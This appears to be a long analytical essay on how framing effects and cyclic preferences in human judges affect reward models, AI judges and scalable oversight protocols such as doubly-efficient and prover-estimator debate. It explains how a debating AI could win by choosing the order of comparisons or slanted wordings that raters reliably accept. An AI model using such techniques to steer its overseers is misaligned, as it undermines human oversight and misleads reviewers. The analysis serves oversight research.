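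In the three studies that did not select their participants, the results of 20 of the 77 people strongly supported a model with cycles too large for changing rankings to explain. Only one of the 20 came from the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues. Ranyard and colleagues also used part of the data to predict who would show cycles in the rest, using Tversky's looser definition of a cycle. Of the 29 people they predicted would show cycles, 20 did, compared with 5 of the other 31.

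Regenwetter and colleagues find that changing rankings could have produced the answers of Tversky's student with the 15% figure, while Ranyard and colleagues find that a cyclic model predicts those answers far better. Both can be right, because a result may be possible under one explanation and much more likely under another. The comparison also favours models that make narrow predictions, as the cyclic model does. The most reasonable reading is that most people don't have stable cycles, but a minority do when the options differ in small steps on one feature and someone has spaced those steps to produce cycles. Regenwetter and colleagues are right that the older literature exaggerated how often this happens.

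### Deciding the winner by deciding the order

A cycle matters to an overseer because it gives whoever arranges the comparisons power over the result. Suppose a hospital picks one of the three triage programs by comparing two of them and then comparing the winner with the third. If the reviewer prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the program left out of the first comparison always wins.

| First comparison | Winner | Second comparison | Program installed |
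|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| A against C | C | C against B | B |
| A against B | A | A against C | C |

Whoever sets the order of comparisons can make any program win by saving it for last. The reviewer answers every question sincerely but is never asked for the comparison that would reveal the cycle in their preferences, because it involves a program that has already lost. Tversky noted the same danger in choosing one applicant from several.

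A weaker cycle gives less control over the outcome to whoever sets the order of comparisons. If the reviewer follows the cycle only two thirds of the time, like the professor, the program saved for last wins 5 times in 9, and each of the others wins 2 times in 9. Asking more people would make the problem worse. If a majority vote of 25 such reviewers, judging independently, decided each comparison, the program saved for last would win about 92% of the time.

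The traditional argument that cycles are irrational is also about a sequence of choices. Someone who owns B and prefers A should be willing to pay a little to swap. They will then pay to swap A for C, and pay again to swap C for B. They now own B again but have less money. Philosophers and economists call such a person a money pump.

The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that a person who sees the whole series of trades coming can refuse to start. People do seem to have this defence to some extent, as Tversky cites evidence that they tend to correct their cycles when someone points them out. But in a decomposition, the judge who approves the third trade may not know about the other two, and so couldn't see where the series leads and refuse on that basis.

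A series of small approvals can do damage even when no second party is trying to profit. Tversky describes a man who means to buy a basic car for $2,089. He agrees to power steering, because the extra cost seems negligible next to the price of a car, and then to a radio for $47 and power brakes for $64. He ends up with a car for $2,593 and realises he would rather have the basic one than pay $504 for the extras. A hospital that approves updates to its triage program one at a time, each making it a little faster and a little less accurate, could end up with a program it would have rejected at the start.

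### What a reward model does with a cycle

Developers often train reward models on comparisons, in which an annotator picks the better of two outputs. The standard formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns the model's scores for the two outputs, r_A and r_B, into a probability:

P(A chosen over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

This probability is above one half exactly when A has the higher score. A cycle would therefore need r_A > r_B, r_B > r_C and r_C > r_A, which no three numbers satisfy. More data or a larger model won't change this, because Tversky's 1969 paper shows that any rule that gives each option one number and prefers the higher number must be transitive.

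Suppose annotators choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. If the training data contain the three comparisons in equal numbers, the model fits them best by giving all three outputs the same score. It then predicts an even split for every pair, as if the annotators had no preferences.

If the data contain only the comparisons of A with B and B with C, the best fit makes A the favourite and predicts that it will beat C 80% of the time, but the annotators would choose C over A two times in three. If the missing comparison were A with B instead, B would be the favourite, and if it were B with C, C would be. So the choice of which pairs to label can decide which output the AI learns to produce.

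This problem arises whether or not individual annotators have cyclic preferences. Three equal groups of annotators with the consistent rankings ABC, BCA and CAB would produce these same two-thirds majorities, and the reward model's predictions would be just as wrong.

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Rémi Munos and colleagues avoid the single score by training a model that compares two outputs and predicts which one people would choose. This model can represent a cycle, but a cycle has no best output, so their method looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average. For the three outputs above, that policy produces each one a third of the time. This answer is coherent, but it is of little use to a hospital that has to install one program.

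AI judges have cycles in their preferences too, as Yi Xu, Laura Ruis and colleagues found in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). They studied a common way of ranking language models, in which an AI judge compares each model's answers with those of one baseline model, and found that the ranking changed with the baseline. Comparing every model with every other and then fitting Bradley–Terry scores gave a ranking closer to the one from human votes, with a correlation of 96.4% instead of 95.0%. A single score can therefore still summarize many comparisons well, if nobody has picked the comparisons selectively.

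*TrustJudge* (2025), by Yidong Wang and colleagues, measured two kinds of contradiction with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. In 23% of cases, the judge gave one answer a higher score but chose the other in a direct comparison, much like the people who priced one bet higher and chose the other. Cycles and similar contradictions appeared in 15% of the groups of answers tested. Changing how the judge's probabilities were turned into verdicts cut these rates to 15% and 4%, respectively. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and newer judges may be more consistent.

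A ranking that changes between occasions could explain the professor's contradictory choices, but it explains an AI judge's less well. GPT-5-mini, for example, rarely changed its answers when Hwang and colleagues repeated a prompt. If a judge that stable prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, it will usually give the same cycle when asked again.

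## What counts as a mistaken answer when the question shapes the preference

A reviewer who accepts a triage program when told it "catches 98" but rejects it when told it "misses 2" has made a mistake, but the contradiction doesn't show which answer is mistaken. A 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler raises the same difficulty. They gave some students a coffee mug and asked at what price they would sell it back, and asked others to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Students in both groups went home with either a mug or cash, but the median value was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, agree that the gap seems irrational, but add that we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

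### Do people find their preferences or make them?

Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), uses a joke from Tversky and Thaler about three baseball umpires to illustrate three views of preference. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, which represents the view that a preference already exists, like a body temperature, and people report it with some error. The second calls them as they are, which represents the view that people know their preferences as they know the multiplication table. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the evidence favours this third view, that people often construct a preference while answering the question.

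Part of his case comes from a comparison with weighing. If we put two objects on a pan balance, and then weigh each on a scale, the same object comes out heavier. In 1988 Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic ran a similar test with two road-safety programs. Program X saved more lives, at a higher cost per life. When people chose between the programs, 67% took X. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programs equally attractive. When X's cost was missing, anyone who wrote in less than the real $55 million must have thought X too expensive and preferred Y. By this test only 4% preferred X.

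Slovic argues that choosing makes people look for a good reason, and saving more lives is a very good one. Filling in a number makes them think about the rate of exchange instead. Both are fair ways to ask what a life is worth, but they give opposite answers.

He limits the claim to important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar decisions, such as those about jobs or surgery. A hospital reviewer doesn't need to construct a preference for fewer missed emergencies over more, but few people have ever had to decide how many minutes of waiting must be saved to justify one missed emergency.

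Charles Plott, who had tried with David Grether to discredit preference reversals, later conceded in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets* that direct tests can reject the theory of rational choice. He said that economists keep the theory because no alternative accomplishes as much. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), he proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have stable preferences but need practice to find out what they are. Under this hypothesis, people's first answers to an unfamiliar problem are erratic, but their choices settle down with repetition, incentives and feedback.

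Economists eventually eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, which fits the view that people have underlying preferences to discover. But someone who loses money whenever two answers disagree has a reason to make them agree, whether or not they had an underlying preference. Jacinto Braga, Steven Humphrey and Chris Starmer also found in 2009 that market experience can remove some inconsistencies and create new ones.

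A better test would give one group a high anchor and another a low one, then give both the same experience without punishing contradictions. If people are discovering their preferences, the two groups should end up with similar answers. If they are constructing them, each group may become perfectly consistent around its own anchor, as the students in the social security experiment did.

Oversight rarely provides the conditions that Plott had in mind. A reviewer can compare an estimate of how many emergencies the program will miss with next year's records, but a reviewer who decides that 2 misses in 100 are acceptable will never see a record showing that the right number was 1.

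### Three standards for the right answer

One standard is the answer a person would give after full reflection and without errors. The philosopher John Rawls described a process in which someone goes back and forth between general principles and judgments about cases, changing whichever seems less secure until they fit. He called the end of this process reflective equilibrium. For example, a reviewer might start from the principle that no gain in speed justifies a missed emergency, then soften it when she notices that it would mean giving every patient an hour's examination while others wait.

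Economists have a related method, which the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification. They treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a standard that doesn't require anyone to guess at hidden preferences. They divide each decision into a set of options X and an "ancillary condition" d. This is a feature of the situation, such as an anchor or the way the options are presented, that may affect the choice but that the evaluator regards as irrelevant to which option is better. C(X, d) is the set of options the person is willing to choose. Option x is unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, if

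y ∉ C(X, d) for every X containing both x and y, and every d.

In other words, the person never chooses y when x is available, however anyone asks. Suppose a reviewer ranks three triage programs as follows:

| Program | Caught in every 100 | Missed in every 100 | Average wait | Rank when told the number caught | Rank when told the number missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 98 | 2 | 40 minutes | 3 | 1 |
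| E | 95 | 5 | 20 minutes | 1 | 2 |
| F | 94 | 6 | 30 minutes | 2 | 3 |

When the question gives the numbers caught, they look much alike, so the reviewer decides by the wait. When it gives the numbers missed, they look very different, so she decides by the misses. She never chooses F when E is available, so E P* F. But she chooses D over E with one wording and E over D with the other, so P* doesn't rank those two. The standard therefore eliminates F but leaves both D and E.

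Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* never contains a cycle if the evaluator knows what the person would choose from every finite set of options. Suppose someone picks a over b, b over c, and c over a, but picks a when all three are available. Then a P* b and b P* c, while a and c are unranked, because the person picks c from the pair but a from all three. A hospital that compares programs only in pairs wouldn't know the three-way choice, and without it P* would contain a cycle.

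The standard also ranks an option among the best in a set if the person would choose it from that set under at least one condition that counts. Bernheim and Rangel show that no other relation with this property settles more comparisons.

The drawback is that new wordings can only remove rankings. One peculiar question that gets the reviewer to pick F over E would remove the only ranking in the table. Bernheim and Rangel therefore let the evaluator exclude some choices, such as those where the situation confuses or manipulates the person, but they want the evaluator to justify each exclusion. Infante and colleagues find the criterion rather unhelpful without such exclusions, and they think adding them turns it into another kind of purification.

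The remaining position is that no answer is privileged. Robert Sugden has argued since 2004 for respecting people's choices without looking for preferences behind them, and thinks that citizens who know their choices depend on context might still want officials to respect those choices. Slovic and two colleagues took a similar position on surveys about the value of nature, and wanted survey designers to work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". On this view an answer is good if the process that produced it was open, logical and not arbitrary.

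The philosopher Douglas MacLean argued that a doctor who explains the options to a patient helps to construct the patient's preference, but has to do so without taking over. An AI assistant that words the subquestions for a hospital reviewer would be in the same position.

### Is there a rational self to consult?

The main objection to purification comes from Infante and colleagues. They say it pictures a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell, and attributes framing effects to the shell and true preferences to the agent. Psychologists have found no such agent. The reasoning behind consistent choices needs a psychological explanation as much as the reasoning behind inconsistent ones.

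They illustrate this with Joe, who takes cream cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently on a cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner is like Joe except that he has unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control. He knows everything about what fruit will do for his health and how much he will enjoy the cake. But there may be no formula that turns those facts into a ranking, and he feels the same pull as Joe towards the more prominent item. If his reasons don't settle which to choose, he makes no error of reasoning by following that pull. So removing all of Joe's errors might not remove the effect of the display.

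Hausman replied that some of these criticisms miss his view, and in *'On the Econ within'* (2016) Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledged that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticised. *The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a different defence. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which is roughly about how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which is roughly about whether the person's attitudes fit together. An evaluator can ask which attitudes would fit together without supposing that an inner rational agent already holds them.

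This defence avoids the psychological problem but leaves a practical one. A reviewer who always accepts the program and one who always rejects it are equally consistent, so a wavering reviewer can't decide between accepting and rejecting by aiming for consistency. According to *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, theorists can require that what is good for a person stays the same across contexts, or they can let the person's own choices settle what is good, but they can't fully have both when those choices change with the context.

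### What people do when they reflect

In 1952 the economist Maurice Allais gave two choices between gambles to Leonard Savage, who helped create the modern theory of rational choice. Savage had to revise his answers. The table shows a version of the choices as a lottery with 100 tickets.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
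| 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Like many people, Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. But his sure-thing principle says to ignore outcomes that the options share, and within each choice, tickets 12–100 pay the same whichever gamble one takes. On the other tickets, Gamble 1 pays the same as Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 the same as Gamble 4. So a person should take 1 and 3, or 2 and 4. Savage laid the gambles out by ticket, decided that he would rather have $500,000 than a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000, and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He believed he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues object that he had merely consulted his feelings about one more choice and let it overrule the others. Another way of comparing the gambles might have led him to give up Gamble 1 instead.

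In 1974, Slovic and Tversky tested whether other people would follow Savage. They gave 29 people choices of this kind, showed them an argument against the position each had taken, and let them choose again. The most common pattern was still to break the principle. The sample was small and the money was imaginary, but a later experiment at the University of Osnabrück, with 147 people and real payments, had a similar result. Before reading the arguments, 60 people broke the principle, and afterwards 61 did.

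That total stayed stable even though many participants changed position. Of the 60 who had broken the principle, 32 changed their choices to fit it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who had followed it, 31 moved to Allais's position after reading his. Together, these 63 people were 43% of participants, and each adopted the position they had just read about.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) found more support for the reflection standard. They asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, whether they wanted each of six rules of rational choice to make a choice for them. About 85% did. To check that people weren't just agreeing with everything, the researchers also offered the opposite of each rule (for example, if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C over A), and only about 10% wanted those. The participants then chose between lotteries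 designed to make them break the rules. Whenever a choice conflicted with a rule they had picked, they could change the choice, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choice | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way each time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
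| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

The percentages are shares of conflicts, not of people. In the few remaining conflicts, people changed something in a way that doesn't fit these columns. Of the three rules shown separately, people corrected themselves least on independence, which is closely related to the sure-thing principle.

The experiments therefore conflict less than they seem to. Hardly anyone can give a good reason for preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, and people who want to avoid such cycles usually fix them. Allais had a reason for his choices, since Gamble 1 removes all risk of ending up with nothing. At Osnabrück, 50 people broke the principle in Allais's direction in their final choices, while only 11 broke it in the other direction, which nobody defends. Reflection seems good at removing inconsistencies that people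 can't justify but poor at settling those supported by an argument.

Reconsideration can also produce changes that deserve little trust. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated the independence test online with 500 people. Participants changed their choices in 31% of conflicts with the rule and in the same share of conflicts with its senseless opposite. Fatigue may matter too. In a version of the laboratory experiment where keeping a choice for oneself cost $1, people left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

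The choice of arguments can matter a lot. If everyone at Osnabrück had read only Savage's argument, and it had moved nobody who already followed the principle, the share breaking the principle would have fallen from 41% to 19%. With only Allais's argument, and a similar assumption, the share would have risen to 63%. In another experiment, though, people who read both arguments switched about as readily as those who read only the opposing one, so they were probably not just obeying the experimenter. The 147-person experiment didn't vary the order of the arguments, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers endorsed different general principles depending on which dilemma they had read first, and reflective equilibrium requires moving between cases and principles in this way.

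### The triage questions under each standard

The right answers to the factual questions in the triage tree don't depend on the reviewer's preferences. The number of missed strokes, for example, is the same whatever a reviewer says. Records or a trial on busy nights could show which answers are right. Infante and colleagues accept calling similar cases mistakes, such as when a household pays more than it needs to for the same electricity. Agreement across wordings isn't enough to show that an answer is right, because reviewers could give the same wrong number every time.

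A question about "seriously ill" patients joins this group only once the hospital has defined the term, and choosing the definition is a trade-off.

Whether 2 misses in 100 are acceptable is entirely a matter of trade-offs. Under the reflection standard, the reviewers would see both wordings and the arguments on each side, and the protocol would use their settled answers. This works if reviewers who first saw "catches 98" and those who first saw "misses 2" end up approving the program at similar rates. If approval stays at 70% in one group and 40% in the other, the groups' settled answers still differ, and the standard provides no way to choose between them.

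If no answer counts as the correct one, the hospital can only set a fair procedure in advance, including who writes the question, and accept the result. That is reasonable when a neutral committee writes the question. In a debate, the AI arguing for approval helps write the question, and the hospital could object to the procedure but not say that the answer was wrong.

Bernheim and Rangel's standard settles only some cases. Suppose the highest number of misses a reviewer will accept varies from 1 to 4 in 100, depending on how the question is worded. A program that misses 1 passes under every wording, and one that misses 5 fails under every wording. A program that misses 2 passes under some wordings and fails under others, so the standard doesn't settle whether it is acceptable. The hospital could narrow this range by discarding answers that reviewers take back once they have seen both wordings,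 which is where reflection has the best record. For cases that are still unsettled, it needs a default, such as keeping its present system, which it must choose on other grounds.

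## How a shifted answer passes through the oversight protocols

A hospital can fall back on a default only if it notices that its reviewers' answer depends on the wording. This dependence is easy to miss in an oversight protocol, because people are never asked most of the questions and are usually asked the rest in only one wording. How a shifted answer affects the verdict depends on who writes the question and what the protocol compares the answer with.

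Scalable oversight depends on reaching questions "where human judgment can be relied upon", as UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, puts it. The formal protocols rely on that judgment at different points, and their proofs show fairly exactly where.

### Doubly-efficient debate

In doubly-efficient debate, a 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, an honest debater needs little more computing power than the task itself requires, and the number of human answers need not grow with the task's length.

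In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. She writes a plan for reviewing the literature: find the studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and combine what is left statistically. This plan is the procedure M. Whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of judgement, so that step is a question for the human oracle. The debate runs as follows:

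1. One AI, called A, carries out the plan and shows its work. At each step that needs human judgement, A states what share of raters would say yes.
2. The debate records a yes or a no at random, with the probability that A stated, and moves on. Both AIs contribute to the random draw, so neither can control it.
3. A second AI, B, checks each step and can stop the debate by objecting to the share that A stated.
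4. If B objects, human raters answer that one question. A wins if the share who say yes is close enough to the forecast, and otherwise B wins.
5. If B never objects, the result at the end of the plan stands.

Suppose A leaves out a study and states that 75% of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If B objects and about 75% of raters do find one, A wins. The rules don't test whether the study has such a flaw. Even if the study is sound and raters misjudge it because of how the question describes it, 75% is still the correct forecast and B gains nothing by objecting. If another description would lower the share to 45%, a forecast of 45% would pass under that description.

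An accurate forecast of a biased response therefore passes the check. This is consistent with the proof, which guarantees only that the debate will reproduce the result M would reach with these raters. A designer who wants the raters to see a second wording, or B's argument that the first is misleading, has to add a step for that to the plan.

Training makes the AIs better at predicting raters, including how raters respond to wording. After training, no humans take part, and developers trust A's answer as long as B doesn't object. Any effect of wording that the AIs learned from raters would carry over to answers that no rater sees.

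Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is "fallible in many ways" and leave open what happens when the oracle is wrong about some questions. They suggest studying errors on a limited set of questions or on a randomly selected set. Framing errors don't fit the random case well, because they occur wherever somebody has chosen a misleading wording.

### When the AI writes the plan

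In the caffeine example, the researcher wrote the plan and so also wrote the question about flaws. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover the case where she asks only whether caffeine improves learning, and A has to write the plan, justify each step and carry it out. The human check M then consists of confirming that every step of the plan is clearly correct and then executing the plan.

In complexity theory, a text that someone offers as proof of a claim is a witness, and here the witness w is the plan with its justification. For a claim x, the theorem requires that

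- if x is true, P[M(x, w) = 1] > 2/3 for at least one plan w;
- if x is false, P[M(x, w) = 1] < 1/3 for every plan w.

The theorem's condition on false claims assumes that judges resist framing. "Every plan" covers anything the AI could write within the length limit, including a plan that puts the frightening case first, or one that asks about snake bites and diving injuries instead of strokes. In the proof, Brown-Cohen and colleagues let a dishonest debater write any plan, then state that the full check "clearly" rejects it at least two thirds of the time. This follows from the definition, but the proof can't establish whether people behave as the definition requires.

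The triage program from the earlier example shows how the condition can fail. A majority of 25 reviewers accepts the program about 98% of the time with the "catches" wording and rejects it about 85% of the time with the "misses" wording. An AI arguing for approval can use the first wording in its plan, and an AI arguing against approval can use the second. Both plans pass easily, but the program can't be both acceptable and unacceptable, so the human check accepts a plan for a false claim.

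A theorist could avoid the contradiction by calling a claim true whenever some plan for it passes. The theorem would then hold, but "the program is acceptable" and "the program is unacceptable" would both count as true. This is a formal version of the difficulty from the previous section, that there may be no fact about how many misses are acceptable.

A plan written by the AI also requires much more of the people involved than one a researcher writes in advance. They have to be safe from every text the AI might produce, rather than just answer one set of questions well. Experiments can refute the claim that people are safe in this way but can't establish it, because a framing study tests only a few wordings that psychologists thought of.

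The protocol offers some protection because raters have to confirm that each step of the plan is clearly correct. B could object to the step that introduces the "catches" wording, and raters would then judge whether that wording is fair. But A also wins this dispute if it accurately predicts their answer. Experiments by Holmes and colleagues suggest that people who notice slanted wording resist it in some cases but not others.

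### How far a shift can spread

Even when wording moves each answer only slightly, a long procedure can turn small shifts into a large one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit this with a condition on M. Let O be the human oracle and O′ any other oracle. M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every input x,

|P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K × δ

where M^O is M running on the answers from O, and δ is the largest difference between the two oracles' probabilities on any question. If K is 3 and a change of wording moves every answer by at most 5 percentage points, the final probability can move by up to 15 points. A procedure that approved the triage program with probability 80% could fall to 65%, just below the two thirds that counts as a yes.

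The value of K depends on how M combines the answers. Suppose a safety checklist has twenty independent steps that must all hold, and judges confirm each one with probability 0.98. The whole list passes with probability 0.98²⁰, or 67%. If a slightly harsher wording lowers each probability to 0.96, the list passes with probability 0.96²⁰, or 44%. A shift of 2 points at each step has become a shift of 23 points in the verdict, so K must be above 11. Taking a majority vote of several people gives different results:

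| Rule | Chance of a yes from each person | Chance that the rule gives a yes |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty steps, one person each, all must say yes | 98%, then 96% | 67%, then 44% |
| One step, majority of 25 people | 98%, then 96% | over 99.9% both times |
| One step, majority of 25 people | 52.5%, then 47.5% | 60%, then 40% |

The majority vote almost eliminates the small shift when nearly everyone agrees, but enlarges it about fourfold when opinion is evenly divided. If 25 people voted on each of the twenty steps, the list would pass almost every time with either wording. So small shifts distort the result most on questions that divide people, as questions about acceptable trade-offs often do.

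Brown-Cohen and colleagues need the Lipschitz condition for another reason. A's forecasts are never perfect, and in a plan with thousands of steps, tiny errors could add up to a different verdict. The condition limits this effect but still allows the oracle O to be as biased as people are. The number of human answers also grows with K². Any procedure with T steps has a K of at most roughly T, and the method saves human effort only if K is well below the square root of T. For a plan with 10,000 steps, K must be well below 100, which rules out a plan where every step has to hold.

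The condition gives useful limits only for small shifts. With a K of 3, the 7-point effect of question order on Clinton's rating could become 21 points, and the average 26-point gap in disease problems could become 78 points, a limit that rules out almost no verdict.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In doubly-efficient debate, A has to write out the whole argument, which is a practical drawback. For a large piece of software, that would mean explaining how and why every part works. The original 2018 debate protocol avoided this by letting the AIs expand only the branch in dispute. But it has a weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it had come up in experiments.

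Suppose an AI called Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. She splits the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Her opponent, Bob, can run a quick test which shows that the number isn't prime, so he knows that at least one of her claims is false. But neither of them knows where the flaw is, because finding a factor of a large enough number would take far too long, a difficulty that some widely used encryption depends on. If Bob picks a range to dispute, he'll probably pick one where Alice is right. She then splits that range into ten more, and he again can't tell which to dispute.

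Framing causes a different kind of failure from obfuscated arguments. In the prime number example, the judge never gives a wrong answer, and the debate fails because no one can direct the judge to the false claim. When a reviewer accepts a program that "catches 98", the question is short and easy to find, and both AIs may know exactly what is wrong with it, but the failure is in the judge's answer. Obfuscated arguments would therefore still work on a judge who was unaffected by wording, and a debater who could find every flaw would still lose if the judge misjudged the flaw after seeing it.

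Solving one problem therefore doesn't solve the other. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) lists "good human input" as a requirement separate from a solution to obfuscated arguments. Most recent theoretical progress has been on obfuscated arguments.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Their July 2026 revision works like this:

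1. Alice, the prover, states an answer. Bob, the estimator, states how likely he thinks it is that the claim is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims. He does nothing else in the debate.
4. The protocol draws answers to the subclaims from Bob's probabilities, combines them, and compares the result with his earlier probability for the whole claim. Alice earns a reward if she correctly said which way he was wrong.
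5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the process repeats with that subclaim as the claim in question.
6. At the bottom, the protocol compares Bob's probability with a human answer. If Bob said 60%, Alice said that was too low and the human says yes, Alice gains 0.4 and Bob loses 0.4. If the human says no, Alice loses 0.6.

In the prime number example, Bob can give each of Alice's ten claims a probability of 90%. She can't tell which one is false, so whichever she picks is probably true, and Bob's estimate for it is only 10 percentage points off. After another split into ten, he is off by about 1 percentage point. Alice's reward depends on the size of his error, so her obfuscated argument earns almost no reward.

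This has a cost for honest arguments, because Bob can also attack a correct claim by doubting each part of it a little. To prevent that, an honest Alice needs a split that is stable. Start from the correct answers to the subclaims, and let someone change them at random so that each one is wrong with probability at most ε. The split is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every way of making such changes,

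P[the combined answer is wrong] ≤ ρ × ε

Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 studies support it, and 66 do. About a quarter of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is about 4. For the checklist of twenty steps that must all hold, ρ is 20. If each step fails 5% of the time and no two ever fail together, some step fails every time and the list never passes. With independent failures, it would still pass 36% of the time. The definition allows for the worst arrangement, so it covers errors that share a cause. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, and its main theorem was wrong as a result. Three of the current authors found the error and fixed it.)

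Stability is necessary for usefulness. Suppose a checklist of twenty steps is correct and a dishonest Bob wants to reject it. He gives the whole list a probability close to zero and each step a probability of 95%. These estimates are consistent if he assumes that the failures never overlap, and he is wrong by only 5 points on any step Alice can choose. She may gain less from exposing that error than she lost earlier. With a ρ of 4, Bob can't do this, because an error of 80 points on the whole claim requires an error of at least 20 points on some part unless his estimates contradict each other. Alice can profit from either the error or the contradiction.

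Soundness, the guarantee against false claims, doesn't need stability. Whatever split a dishonest Alice chooses, Bob can find probabilities that she can't reliably tell from the truth, using somewhat more computing power than she does. This holds on average over many questions, although not for each one. If the only available split of a true claim is unstable, the protocol will tend to reject the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, and argue that people should distrust an argument that depends on the exact combination of many imprecise judgements. A hospital might reject a good triage program because its safety case was a long checklist. (A related proposal that needs only one AI prover, *How to Avoid Debate*, also relies in one version on procedures that tolerate errors in a small share of the human answers.)

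However, the guarantee against false claims depends on the quality of the human answers at the bottom of the debate. Suppose Alice ends by asking whether a program that catches 98 emergencies in 100 is acceptable. Bob thinks a reviewer who saw both wordings would say no, so he puts the probability that it is acceptable at 20%. The human says yes, and Bob loses 0.8. He would have done better by predicting yes, so training will teach him to predict the judge's answer, as it does the estimator in doubly-efficient debate.

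At the bottom of the debate, the protocol requires Alice to give the relevant part of her argument without seeing the rest of the debate. She therefore can't rewrite that part to suit the branch the debate has reached, but she can still use slanted wording everywhere.

Stability partly protects against framing when the effect is rare. If the descriptions of 3 of the 66 supporting studies mislead judges, the majority stands. But questions in a large tree often follow a template. If Alice asks "Is this study free of clear flaws?" 99 times and the wording makes judges lenient, dozens of answers could shift in the same direction. Stability limits the damage only when each answer has a small chance of being wrong, and a shared template can make that chance large for all of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic errors in human input to future work.

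### Do fewer human answers make each one matter more?

Two other papers from 2026 calculate how little the judge needs to look at. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) counts the bits of a debate that a judge must read to reach the right verdict. For an input of a million bits, the count is about 20.

In this method, Alice writes down the result of every step in a long computation, and Bob points to a step he says is wrong. The judge reads only Bob's pointer, the result of that step, and its two inputs, so the whole verdict depends on that one step. If the computation has a million steps, the pointer takes about 20 bits and the check takes 3. The proof assumes that the judge is a machine that can't misread a bit and that both debaters have unlimited computing power. The paper lists as an open problem how questions about human values would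 change the number of bits.

In October, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplified prover-estimator debate. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and answers each one. Bob can win immediately by showing that the split is too sensitive to errors, meaning that it isn't ρ-stable. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how the answers combine, and the debate continues on that subclaim. A human judges the final subclaim.

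If Alice claims that 66 of 99 studies support her when most do not, at least a quarter of the 66 must be wrong, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a false subclaim. The rules don't allow her to make a fragile argument, such as claiming a bare majority of 50 studies, where one error would overturn the claim and Bob would have to check all 50. If the chance of picking a false subclaim is at least 1/ρ at each of d levels, each run catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 runs would catch it 95% of the time. The full tree would have 99³ questions at the bottom, or nearly a million.

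Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better if its only information about human judgement comes from answers to questions. To be right 95% of the time here, Bob and the judge would need at least 58 answers in total, including any Bob gets by predicting the judge. For three levels of twenty steps that must all hold, they would need at least 7,200.

Having few human answers can make each one more important, but not if the AIs can predict them. If both AIs can predict that reviewers will always accept a program that "catches 98", the verdict will be the same as if people had answered every question in the tree, so collecting fewer answers neither increases nor reduces the bias.

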